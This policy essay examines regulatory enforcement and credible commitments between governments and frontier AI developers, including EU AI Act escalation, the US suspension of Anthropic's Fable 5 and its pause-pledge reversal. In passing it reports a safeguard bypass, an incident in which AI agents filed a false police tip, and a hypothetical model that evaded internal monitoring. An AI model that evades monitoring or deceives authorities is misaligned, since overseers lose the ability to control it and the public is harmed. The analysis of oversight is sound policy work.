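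If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce it. The Commission can also restrict the model's availability or order its withdrawal or recall. Before it acts, the developer may offer commitments. The Commission can make these legally binding and close the matter, which lets the developer return to cooperation without a fine. The Commission can reopen the case if the developer breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly.

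A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings and can see the documents cited in them, with business secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and experts can usually read the full file under strict terms. These rights protect developers from mistaken fines, but they may discourage some rivals and customers from volunteering documents, because doing so means agreeing that the accused company's lawyers may see them.

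If delay risks serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can skip most of the steps and order interim measures before proceedings open, on the basis of an apparent breach. These measures may include keeping a model off the market. A catastrophic risk calls for this kind of shortcut, although officials would need evidence quickly.

### How fast the Commission should escalate

The Commission calls compliance dialogues the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves its powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. An official promised to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

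Officials have good reason to try dialogue before sanctions, because they are still learning about the models and need developers to be candid. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission early, and might not do so again if the briefing led straight to a penalty.

In a July letter, researchers and civil-society groups asked the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind it, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She also wanted the AI Office to focus on the few developers of the most capable models, since only about 35 people worked on enforcement. A Commission official said the office had 145 staff, with 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the safety team. The Commission has proposed adding 38 employees, subject to the 2027 budget.

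In a second open letter, addressed to the European Council in November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain went further and asked for the full sequence of steps after the information requests, from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. They also argued that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to check those declarations, Uuk reports.

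Both sides can cite the theory of responsive regulation. The Commission has followed the theory's usual order, moving from voluntary documents to formal requests and then to specific questions. But the theory also requires developers to believe that the regulator will take the next step, and the Commission hasn't shown that it can or will. The November questions came about eleven weeks after the first requests, and proceedings in December would begin five months after the attack on Hugging Face. That is quick for a public authority but slow compared with how often developers release new models.

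An early evaluation would address part of the complaint in the letters with fairly little disruption. Customers could keep using the model, and the developer would pay no fine if it cooperated. The Commission would learn whether its access rules work, and other developers would see that it was prepared to use them. But the evaluation would take up many of the office's few specialists. If each evaluation needed eight people for three months, a team of 38 could run four at a time and do little else.

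A fine against an American developer could also harm Europe more than the company. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price". Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to add to these tensions.

Suppose the Commission fined a developer €300 million and the United States responded with an extra 1% tariff on €100 billion of European goods. The tariff would come to €1 billion a year, more than three times the fine, and would fall on exporters and their customers who had nothing to do with AI. American developers can benefit from this pressure without asking for it or threatening to leave Europe. The pressure weakens the upper steps of escalation most, because a fine or a market ban is much more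 likely to provoke Washington than a list of questions.

The letters' signatories replied in July that the regime's credibility "depends on penalties being used in appropriate circumstances". If the Commission backed down whenever Washington objected, American developers would face little more than dialogue. European developers without such protection might reasonably ask why they should face a stricter regime.

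### Testing by agreement in the UK

The UK has no law for frontier AI developers, so its AI Security Institute relies entirely on persuasion. The government founded the institute in 2023 and that year secured pledges from leading companies to let governments test their models before release. But Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had still not given the institute access before release.

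Access improved later that year, when the institute and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In 2025 Anthropic said it had given both institutes versions of its models without the usual protections, along with internal documents about how the safeguards worked. This is deeper access than ordinary customers get, or than the Commission is known to have demanded. Companies have a reason to offer it because the institutes' specialists in cyber and weapons risks provide testing that few private evaluators can match.

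But the institute can't compel a company to hand over a model or its records, wait for test results, fix a weakness or answer a question. It had no power to delay the launch of GPT-5.5 so that it could properly test the final safeguards. A company that dislikes the institute's findings can also give it less access next time.

The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the most powerful models. Its planned bill would have required companies to hand over large models for testing by the institute, according to the Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI as ministers seek to align with Trump administration* (2025). Ministers delayed the bill, partly out of concern that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

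*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) points out that the UK lacks the EU's market-shaping power and the United States' direct influence over the industry. A developer would lose less by delaying a launch in Britain than across the EU, so its threat to delay is more believable in Britain.

Compulsory testing alone seems unlikely to make companies leave, since several already accept such tests voluntarily. The larger risk may be that, once a law requires companies to provide their models, they would stop sharing anything beyond what it requires.

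Ritchie and colleagues recommend a flexible regulator that would oversee the most advanced AI development using broad principles. If the regulator kept testing by agreement as its normal method and compelled only companies that refused, developers would still have a reason to cooperate voluntarily.

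## Promises that regulators and developers can believe

A developer that hands its test results to a regulator can't take them back. The flexible British regulator that Ritchie and colleagues recommend would therefore have to convince developers that it won't punish them for what they volunteer. Economists call a promise a credible commitment when others believe it because breaking it would harm whoever made it or be legally hard. Promises of leniency are often not credible in this sense, even when the officials making them are sincere.

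### Why sincere promises fail

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A policy is time-inconsistent if a government does best to announce it now and abandon it once people have acted on the announcement. In one of their examples, a government uses patents to promise inventors a temporary monopoly, which encourages them to invent. Once the invention exists, the public would gain if everyone could copy it at once, so the government is tempted to break its promise. Inventors who foresee this don't bother to invent.

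A regulator that offers leniency in exchange for candour faces the same temptation. Suppose it promises not to fine developers for incidents they report voluntarily, and a developer discovers that one of its models evaded internal monitoring for a week. The fine would be $300 million, and the regulator has a 10% chance of finding out by itself, so staying silent has an expected cost of $30 million. If the developer thinks the regulator is 20% likely to break its promise, reporting has an expected cost of $60 million, so the developer stays silent. It reports only if it puts that chance below 10%.

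The less a regulator can discover on its own, the more believable its promise has to be. A steeper fine for concealment, as in Livernois and McKenna's pollution model, would also help. If the fine for hiding the incident were $900 million, silence would have an expected cost of $90 million, and the developer would report as long as it thought the chance of a broken promise was below 30%.

Concern for its reputation also gives a regulator a reason to keep its promises, because if it breaks its word to one developer, the others will probably report less to it. But this concern restrains officials least after the worst incidents. If an AI agent has shut down a hospital, officials face immediate public demands for a penalty, while the reports that a penalty would discourage would have arrived years later, perhaps under a different government.

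Candour can also raise the standard a developer has to meet. Martin Weitzman studied this "ratchet effect" in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). His model fits factory managers in a planned economy, who earn a bonus for beating a target but then face a higher target the next year. Let b be the bonus for each extra unit, λ the share of any excess that planners add to the next target, and r the manager's annual discount rate. For a manager who stays in the job indefinitely, an extra unit is worth only

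b / (1 + λ/r)

If planners add half of the excess to the next target and the discount rate is 10%, the manager keeps the equivalent of one sixth of the bonus.

Suppose an AI safeguard must block 95% of known attacks, and a developer could cheaply reach 99%. If the developer expects officials to demand 99% from its next model, which may be harder to protect, it has a reason to stop at 95%. It could also reach 99% and report 95%, which would be safer for the public but would mislead the regulator about what is feasible. A regulator can reduce this problem by freezing the standard for a fixed period, but a two-year freeze would cover several generations of models, and safety standards sometimes need to rise quickly.

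In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994), Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom to learn what stops governments from changing the terms after companies have invested. A telephone company can't dig up its cables and take them elsewhere, so a government can force prices down once the network exists. Levy and Spiller found that private investment held up where the law limited the regulator's discretion, where changing the law was itself difficult, and where courts or other bodies enforced both limits. Countries met these conditions in different ways, and Jamaica did so by writing the terms into a licence that the company could defend in court.

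AI developers have less at stake in any one country than a telephone company does, since they can serve a country without owning a building there. But if they withdraw a model from a market, they can't take back what they told officials there, just as a telephone company can't take its buried cables with it.

### Restraint and resolve

Regulators have to make two promises that are in tension. They must convince developers that they won't act arbitrarily, and convince the public and the companies that pay to comply that they will enforce the rules even when doing so is painful.

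Another of Kydland and Prescott's examples shows why the second promise is hard to keep. A government announces that it won't build dams to protect houses on a flood plain. People know that the government will build the dams anyway once enough houses are there, so they build on the plain. Similarly, a developer can release a risky model and expect officials to tolerate it once hospitals, banks and millions of voters use it.

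*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Swiss financial regulator FINMA. It had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and expressed concerns about it for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

Procedures can make both promises more believable, but a procedure that supports one often weakens the other.

| Procedure | Does it prevent arbitrary action? | Does it help officials enforce when it hurts? |
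|---|---|---|
| Notice and deadlines | Yes: the developer can correct a mistake before a sanction | Notice delays action; a deadline for officials forces a decision |
| Confidentiality | Partly: it keeps secrets from rivals | No: outsiders can't see whether officials acted |
| Limits on the use of disclosed material | Yes: a voluntary report can't become the case against its author | No: officials give up some evidence |
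| Written reasons | Yes: officials must tie facts to a rule | Yes, if they must also explain inaction |
| Court approval | Yes: a judge checks the evidence first | It slows action but makes a later political retreat harder |
| Appeal | Yes: it corrects errors afterwards | Not if the sanction waits for the outcome |
| Automatic triggers | Yes: officials can't single out a company | Yes: no official has to choose the painful option |
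| Fixed review dates | Yes: the terms hold until the date | Partly: officials must revisit the rule, but can't tighten it sooner |

Limits on how a regulator can use developers' reports work best when they are narrow, because complete immunity would let a reckless developer escape punishment by confessing first. American pilots can report unsafe events to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator then waives penalties for many inadvertent violations, but not for crimes or accidents. An AI regulator could likewise ignore a developer's report when it decides on a fine, but still use evidence from other sources.

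Automatic triggers are the best way to make a promise to enforce believable. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall by a set amount, so nobody has to make that decision during a panic. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that such rules only move discretion elsewhere, because someone still has to define, measure and verify the trigger. Deciding whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack takes more judgement than reading a stock index, and a developer close to the threshold will dispute the test.

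They also want a supervisor to record its decisions *not* to act, and someone else to review them. A duty to explain inaction is one of the few legal safeguards against officials who do too little, as most protect companies from overreach.

Advance notice is the hardest safeguard to reconcile with an emergency. According to Lawfare, one American law on supply-chain security requires several officials to agree and the government to give a company 30 days' notice before excluding it from federal contracts. If criminals were already using a model to break into power stations, 30 days would be far too long. An emergency order that lapses after a few days unless an independent body extends it would let officials act first and justify the decision soon afterwards. The US government had no such procedure when it faced this kind of decision in June 2026.

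### How Washington took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

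Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. Slaughter and May note that Amazon reportedly dealt with the Treasury Secretary, who does not directly oversee AI testing.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were needed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A source close to the company told CNN that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, Gold reports in *AI regulation is a mess,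 and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs*.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. One was a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence for a technology if it sees an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the use of this regulation odd, since it concerns particular countries and the order covered foreigners from every country. Lutnick also did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

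He used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the usual public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The two sides disagreed about the danger and about what had happened before the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the method could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. If so, the company had some informal warning. But according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow method that revealed a few minor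 flaws, which other public models could also find.

Anthropic later tested a series of models on the example in which Fable had written code to exploit a flaw. All of them could do the same, including the much less capable Haiku 4.5, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company had an obvious interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who had seen the research, also thought nothing in it justified such a strong reaction.

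The order also overturned a legal reading that, according to Mayer Brown, companies across the industry had relied on. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had not treated remote access to cloud software as an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Levy and Spiller warned about this kind of change, in which a government reinterprets the terms after companies have built their businesses around them.

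The US government eased the restrictions within two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 approved American organisations to use Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick warned that he could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

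Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but rejected harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to help with testing, and a large allocation of computing power. It had already been voluntarily letting government partners test its models for almost two years. Now part of that cooperation had become a condition for selling its products. Other developers might see this as a reason to volunteer less.

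Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, accepted that national security requires discretion but objected to "the absence of any meaningful process". R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the government had imposed the kind of mandatory preclearance the president had just ruled out. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but criticises a decision made without formal tests or agreed thresholds. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that executives at frontier companies told Politico this ad hoc approach was worse than anything the previous administration had proposed. Many in the industry had backed Donald Trump because he promised to leave AI alone.

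These critics are right about the missing reasons and review, but acting quickly was not in itself a mistake. If the method had been as dangerous as Sacks claimed, a month of consultation would have helped attackers. Officials could still have sent Anthropic the evidence with the order, limited the order to a week, and asked an independent expert to check the finding in that time.

The suspension made the government's promise of enforcement more believable in one respect, because officials had shut off a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Even if Anthropic lost only $1 million in sales a day, it would have lost $18 million in the 18 days before Washington lifted the controls, or 18 times California's maximum penalty for a violation.

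But a sanction improves safety only if developers can make it less likely by being careful, and they had little reason to think they could. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. The government was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which had earlier refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Such a threat gives developers more reason to stay on good terms with the officials in charge than to take precautions.

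The case may also discourage people from reporting weaknesses. The next researcher who finds a way around a partner's safeguards will know that a report could take the partner's product offline worldwide within days.

### Executive Order 14409 and the White House accord

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which relied on cooperation. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers could ask the government whether a model qualified and give the government early access to it. Together they would then choose trusted partners to receive the model before others.

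Trump's order includes some of the right procedural promises. It calls for confidentiality, protection of intellectual property, safeguards against misuse by insiders, and limits on how agencies use and disclose what they receive. It also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit.

These promises have little legal force. The ban on licensing applies only to the section that contains it, and the order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. Lutnick could therefore demand a licence under export law without violating the order. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a contract or another law. A later president could revoke the order, as Trump did with his predecessor's order on AI.

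Developers may also be unable to tell whether their models qualify, because the director of the National Security Agency decides this using a classified test of the models' cyber abilities. Secrecy makes the test harder to game, but also makes it harder to notice if officials apply it unevenly. In September, advocacy groups complained to the president that the framework itself was confidential, in a letter published by ARI (2026), which campaigns for responsible AI policy. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a different concern, that major developers could decline to take part.

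In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the 308-word White House accord. The companies agreed to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. Signing publicly has some value because journalists can ask a company what it has done to honour the accord. But the accord is voluntary, and the White House did not directly answer when the Associated Press asked how it would monitor compliance.

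Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, said companies' voluntary commitments under the previous president had at least included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law".

Soon afterwards, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that its agents had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website in Philadelphia. The White House replied that such notifications were "not optional". Requiring companies to report incidents like this may be reasonable, but a developer could conclude from the reply that volunteering information brings new obligations and no credit.

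### Anthropic's abandoned pause pledge

Developers' promises can also be time-inconsistent. In 2023, Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development of more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The pledge was easy to make at the time, because the company's models were far from the dangerous levels it described. In February 2026, as those levels came closer, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

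Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. If only the most cautious developer stops, less cautious ones may take its customers and researchers and set the industry's standards. Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on reporting but worried that, without a fixed threshold, danger could grow gradually with no single moment that forced Anthropic to stop. The new condition also excuses Anthropic from pausing when competition is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners and the old pledge would have mattered most.

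Openly dropping a promise that a company no longer intends to keep has some merit, since a regulator that relied on the old pledge would have been misled about what the company would do. But Anthropic could drop its promise by rewriting its own document. It owed no money for doing so, and nobody outside the company could enforce the promise.

A stronger promise would put something valuable at risk. Anthropic could have deposited $2 billion with a trustee, to be forfeited if it trained a model beyond a stated level without the promised safeguards. The company would then have a financial reason to keep its pledge unless breaking it was worth more than $2 billion. The deposit would not answer Kaplan's objection, because rivals would still continue while the company held back.

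### A contract that waits for enough signatures

In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed a way around this objection. Developers would sign a contract that gave outside supervisors the power to stop certain actions, but this power would take effect only after a set number of companies had signed. Many treaties similarly bind nobody until enough countries have ratified them.

A team of supervisors would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Their pay would come from a pooled fund, so that no company paid its own supervisors. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. A supervisor could stop the company from

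- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing;
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability;
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment.

Each company could start on its own by publishing who makes such decisions, how long it takes to build a model, and how long independent reviewers need to check it. The company would also publish in advance what reviewers must finish before the next step begins. None of this requires the company to slow down, so it has less reason to wait for its rivals.

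Suppose, as an invented example, that there are five developers and that pausing alone costs a developer $3 billion. If at least four pause together, each of them ends up $1 billion better off than if all five keep racing, because a disaster becomes less likely. A contract that requires four signatures is then safe to sign, because it has no effect until four developers have signed, and at that point each signatory gains.

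But a fifth developer that didn't sign might do better still, because it would enjoy the same reduction in risk while taking customers from the other four. If that left it $3 billion better off, every developer would want to be the one that didn't sign. Requiring all five signatures would remove this advantage but let any one company block the agreement. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not propose how many signatures to require. They acknowledge that the contract would not bind developers outside the group, and that once a developer has published a model's weights, there is no company in which to place a supervisor.

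They acknowledge that a company facing a stop on years of work could leave the contract, restructure, or move the work to a country where the contract does not apply. They want the contract to state the consequences of each, and they want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to require supervision before providing money, insurance or computing power. Even then, they expect the arrangement to bind only willing companies, and they conclude that lasting oversight needs licensing and sanctions set by law.

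Leaving would have to cost a developer more than the worst stop would. If a delayed release costs a developer $10 million a day, a 90-day stop costs it $900 million. If leaving costs $200 million in higher insurance premiums and lost customers, the developer will leave as soon as it expects a stop longer than 20 days. A notice period would help if the supervisor's powers stayed in force until it ended. With six months' notice, a developer couldn't escape a 90-day stop by resigning on the first day. The contract would also have to say whether the remaining companies stay bound if one withdrawal leaves too few signatories.

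Cloud providers may not be reliable enforcers. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, and Google develops its own frontier models, so both could lose money by cutting off a company that left. Google might also gain by cutting off a rival, which could make it too willing to do so.

The plan for the independent body also has a gap. Only this body could extend an emergency stop, so it would often have to judge whether a model was too dangerous to release. But under the proposed terms, it would not regulate or evaluate models or inspect their weights. It would need either its own technical staff or a great deal of trust in the supervisors whose decisions it reviewed. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of the kind it recommends, so they could benefit if companies adopted the idea.

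A strong precedent for supervising AI developers by contract is the New York clearing house, an association of banks that supervised its members before the United States had a central bank. When rumours spread about a member, the association examined its books and published the findings. It could suspend or expel a bank that failed the examination. Expulsion was a serious threat because members settled payments through the clearing house and relied on its emergency credit in a panic. An AI developer that left a supervisory contract would lose nothing comparable unless its customers and suppliers made supervision a condition of doing business.

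## What developers can move, and what they have moved

A developer can escape a law only by putting part of its business beyond the law's reach. It can withhold a product, build data centres abroad, train its models there, transfer staff and model weights, or change its legal seat. These moves differ so much in cost and speed that a threat to "leave" means little unless the company says which it would make.

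### Five moves and what each escapes

| Move | Main costs | Speed | Can the company reverse it? | Rules it escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a product | Lost sales; customers who settle with a rival | Hours to days | Easily, though some customers won't return | Rules on selling in the territory |
| Siting new data centres abroad | Long contracts; distance from customers | About two years or more | Hardly | Local limits on land, power and water |
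| Running training abroad | Rented chips; greater risk of theft | Weeks if capacity is free, years if not | Yes, between training runs | Rules tied to where training happens, such as some copyright law |
| Moving staff and weights | Resignations; another copy to protect | Under an hour for weights, months or years for staff | Hardly, once staff have resigned | Inspections of premises; local employment law |
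| Moving the legal seat | Shareholder approval, legal fees and, for a move abroad, tax | Months | Yes, but slowly | Company law, such as directors' duties |

A company can withhold a product almost immediately, as Anthropic did on the evening of the government's order in June 2026. The main cost is lost income. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic keeps 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. At that rate, a hypothetical developer with $40 billion of annual revenue, a fifth of it from the EU, would lose about $14.5 million for each day it stayed out of the EU. After 83 days, its losses would exceed the EU's maximum fine, which is $1.2 billion for a company of that size.

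That sum assumes that the computers behind the European service would stand idle. Anthropic told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity. A developer with excess demand can sell the same capacity to customers elsewhere, so it loses little at first by staying out of Europe. A threat to withhold a product is therefore more believable when computing capacity is scarce. The loss grows later, as European banks and hospitals build their systems on a rival's model.

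New data centres take much longer. *Le géant de l'IA Anthropic reconnaît une perte nette colossale* (2026) quotes an investor who said that sites just starting to seek permits would not operate before the second half of 2028. Commitments to data centres are also hard to undo, even for a company that rents. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, and that some of its power contracts run for 20 years. Reuters reported in September that about 80% of the company's planned computing spending could not be cancelled or was payable regardless of use, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026). A developer with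 such commitments would still owe most of that money if it left the country.

Developers can relocate training more easily than the computing that serves customers, because no customer is waiting for an answer. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, so about two thirds of its computing could in principle take place far from its customers. But the company uses one shared pool of computers for training and for serving customers, and a cluster on another continent would be less useful for serving Americans when it was not being used for training.

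Training abroad would also do little to help developers escape the American safety laws. A training run in Malaysia counts towards the laws' computing threshold just as one in Texas does, and the developer's revenue stays the same.

Model weights are the fastest asset to move. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each fill 2 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can carry in about 27 minutes. The people who know how to improve the model are much harder to move. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Of its roughly 120 staff in China, it reportedly took around 40 core engineers and dismissed most of the rest. It seems to have moved more for access to American investors and technology than because of any safety rule. A San Francisco developer with thousands of employees would probably lose many of them to competitors in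 the same city if it relocated.

Of the things a developer can move, its legal seat matters least for safety law. Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco and its legal seat in Delaware, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public. California's safety law still applies to it. Tesla moved its legal seat from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. The move changed the law governing disputes between shareholders and directors, but not the safety rules for its cars. Moving abroad would be harder for Anthropic. It has given a trust the power to elect most of its directors through a special class of shares, and would have to rebuild that arrangement under foreign law.

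### A game in three steps

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, treat the contest between governments and technology companies as a game. A government starts by deciding whether to regulate conduct on its own territory. Each company then complies, withdraws or evades. By evasion they mean moving an activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to supply customers in the stricter one. In the last step, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad. The players can repeat these steps until the situation settles into one of four end states:

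- no local regulation, because the harm looks small or evasion would cost too much to police;
- compliance, with products adapted to local law;
- a mixture, in which some companies comply and the government puts up with others that evade;
- withdrawal, when a company can neither evade the rules nor bear the cost of following them.

Google avoided EU copyright law by scanning books in the United States, where the "fair use" defence protected it. EU law did not cover copying done there, even though Google then made the search service available to Europeans. Governments can close such gaps. After an appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed a law in 2018 that made the server's location irrelevant.

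Companies evade regulation less often than the ease of moving digital services would suggest, and Lancieri and colleagues attribute this partly to companies expecting governments to respond by extending the law. If moving an activity costs $300 million and saves $100 million a year, the move pays for itself after three years. A company that expects lawmakers to extend the law to cover the moved activity after two years would lose $100 million by moving, so it stays, and lawmakers never have to pass the extension. Companies with large physical assets have another reason to comply, since officials can seize a factory or stop goods at the border.

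The article supports its claim that evasion is rare with examples, not a count of cases. Training AI models may be an exception. The EU's AI Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU. Lancieri and colleagues think this gives developers an incentive to train elsewhere. American developers already have most of their computers in the United States, so they can avoid the law this way without moving anything, while a European developer would have to move its training abroad.

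In the international version of the game, companies can also offer jobs and tax revenue to a country that keeps its rules light. Governments may respond by harmonising their laws, by accepting different rules in different countries, or by insisting on their own rules until the market splits. Alternatively, one large market's rules may spread because companies prefer to sell a single product everywhere, as Apple did when it adopted the EU's required charging port on iPhones worldwide.

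Lancieri and colleagues expect AI regulation to fragment, with occasional cooperation, because governments treat the technology as a matter of national security. Most of the leading Western developers have since signed the EU's code of practice, which is some evidence of more convergence than Lancieri and colleagues predicted. But signing the code doesn't oblige a company to behave the same way outside Europe.

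### Threats compared with acts

| Episode | Threat or warning | What became of the rule | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the EU AI Act, 2023 | To cease operating in the EU if it could not comply | The final act set separate duties for general-purpose models without classing them all as high-risk | Retracted the remark within days, opened EU offices and later signed the code |
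| OpenAI and California's SB 1047, 2024 | That engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state | The governor vetoed it; the narrower SB 53 followed in 2025 | Kept its headquarters in San Francisco |
| OpenAI and Italy's privacy regulator, 2023 | None | The regulator lifted its order after OpenAI made changes | Blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, then returned |
| Google's Bard chatbot and EU privacy law, 2023 | None | Unchanged | Launched in the EU almost four months after the US and UK |
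| Apple and the EU's Digital Markets Act, 2024 | To hold back its new AI features | Unchanged when the features arrived | Released most of them on EU iPhones five months after the US |
| Meta and EU privacy law, 2024 | To withhold models that handle images as well as text | The law stayed; regulators explained how it applies to AI training | Denied EU companies a licence for those models, but launched a text assistant in 2025 |

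OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the 2023 remark to reporters in London while the European Parliament was working on its version of the act. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. TIME reported the following month that OpenAI had been lobbying EU officials for changes, some of which Parliament adopted. The remark was part of a negotiation, and nobody can know what OpenAI would have done under the stricter draft.

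A more basic weakness of the warning about SB 1047 was that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever its offices were, as its author, Scott Wiener, pointed out. Moving engineers to Texas would not have exempted a developer. A year later, when OpenAI needed the state attorney general's agreement to its corporate restructuring, the company promised to stay in California. Altman said he had told the attorney general that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued.

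Companies have acted more narrowly than they threatened to. They held back a single product, usually for weeks or months, then made it available after changing it or learning how officials would apply the law. Most of these cases arose under privacy or competition law, so they are weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a demand for deeper safety audits.

Threats to leave may still be real. In the first two cases, lawmakers softened or dropped the rule, so nobody found out whether the company would have left. SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models are better tests because both took effect. In November 2026, Anthropic was still giving investors a San Francisco address, and both it and OpenAI were answering the European Commission's questions. But neither regime has yet imposed a large fine or a demanding inspection on a frontier developer, so developers have faced only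 mild pressure to leave.

Older disputes show that a partial withdrawal can last. Google closed its news service in Spain in 2014 rather than pay publishers, and reopened it only in 2022, after the law had changed. Meta has blocked news on its platforms in Canada since 2023 for a similar reason. Google threatened to do the same there but agreed to pay C$100 million a year instead. News earns these companies little directly, so they could afford to drop it. In the participation condition, the value of staying was small for that service, however large it was for the company as a whole. A regulator facing a threat to withdraw should therefore estimate what the product in question earns in its territory.

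### Data centres and the elections of November 2026

In the second half of 2026, American companies were openly looking abroad for computing capacity. Most of the evidence points to a shortage of acceptable sites with enough power as the reason, though opponents of AI safety laws could easily present the search as the exit they had predicted.

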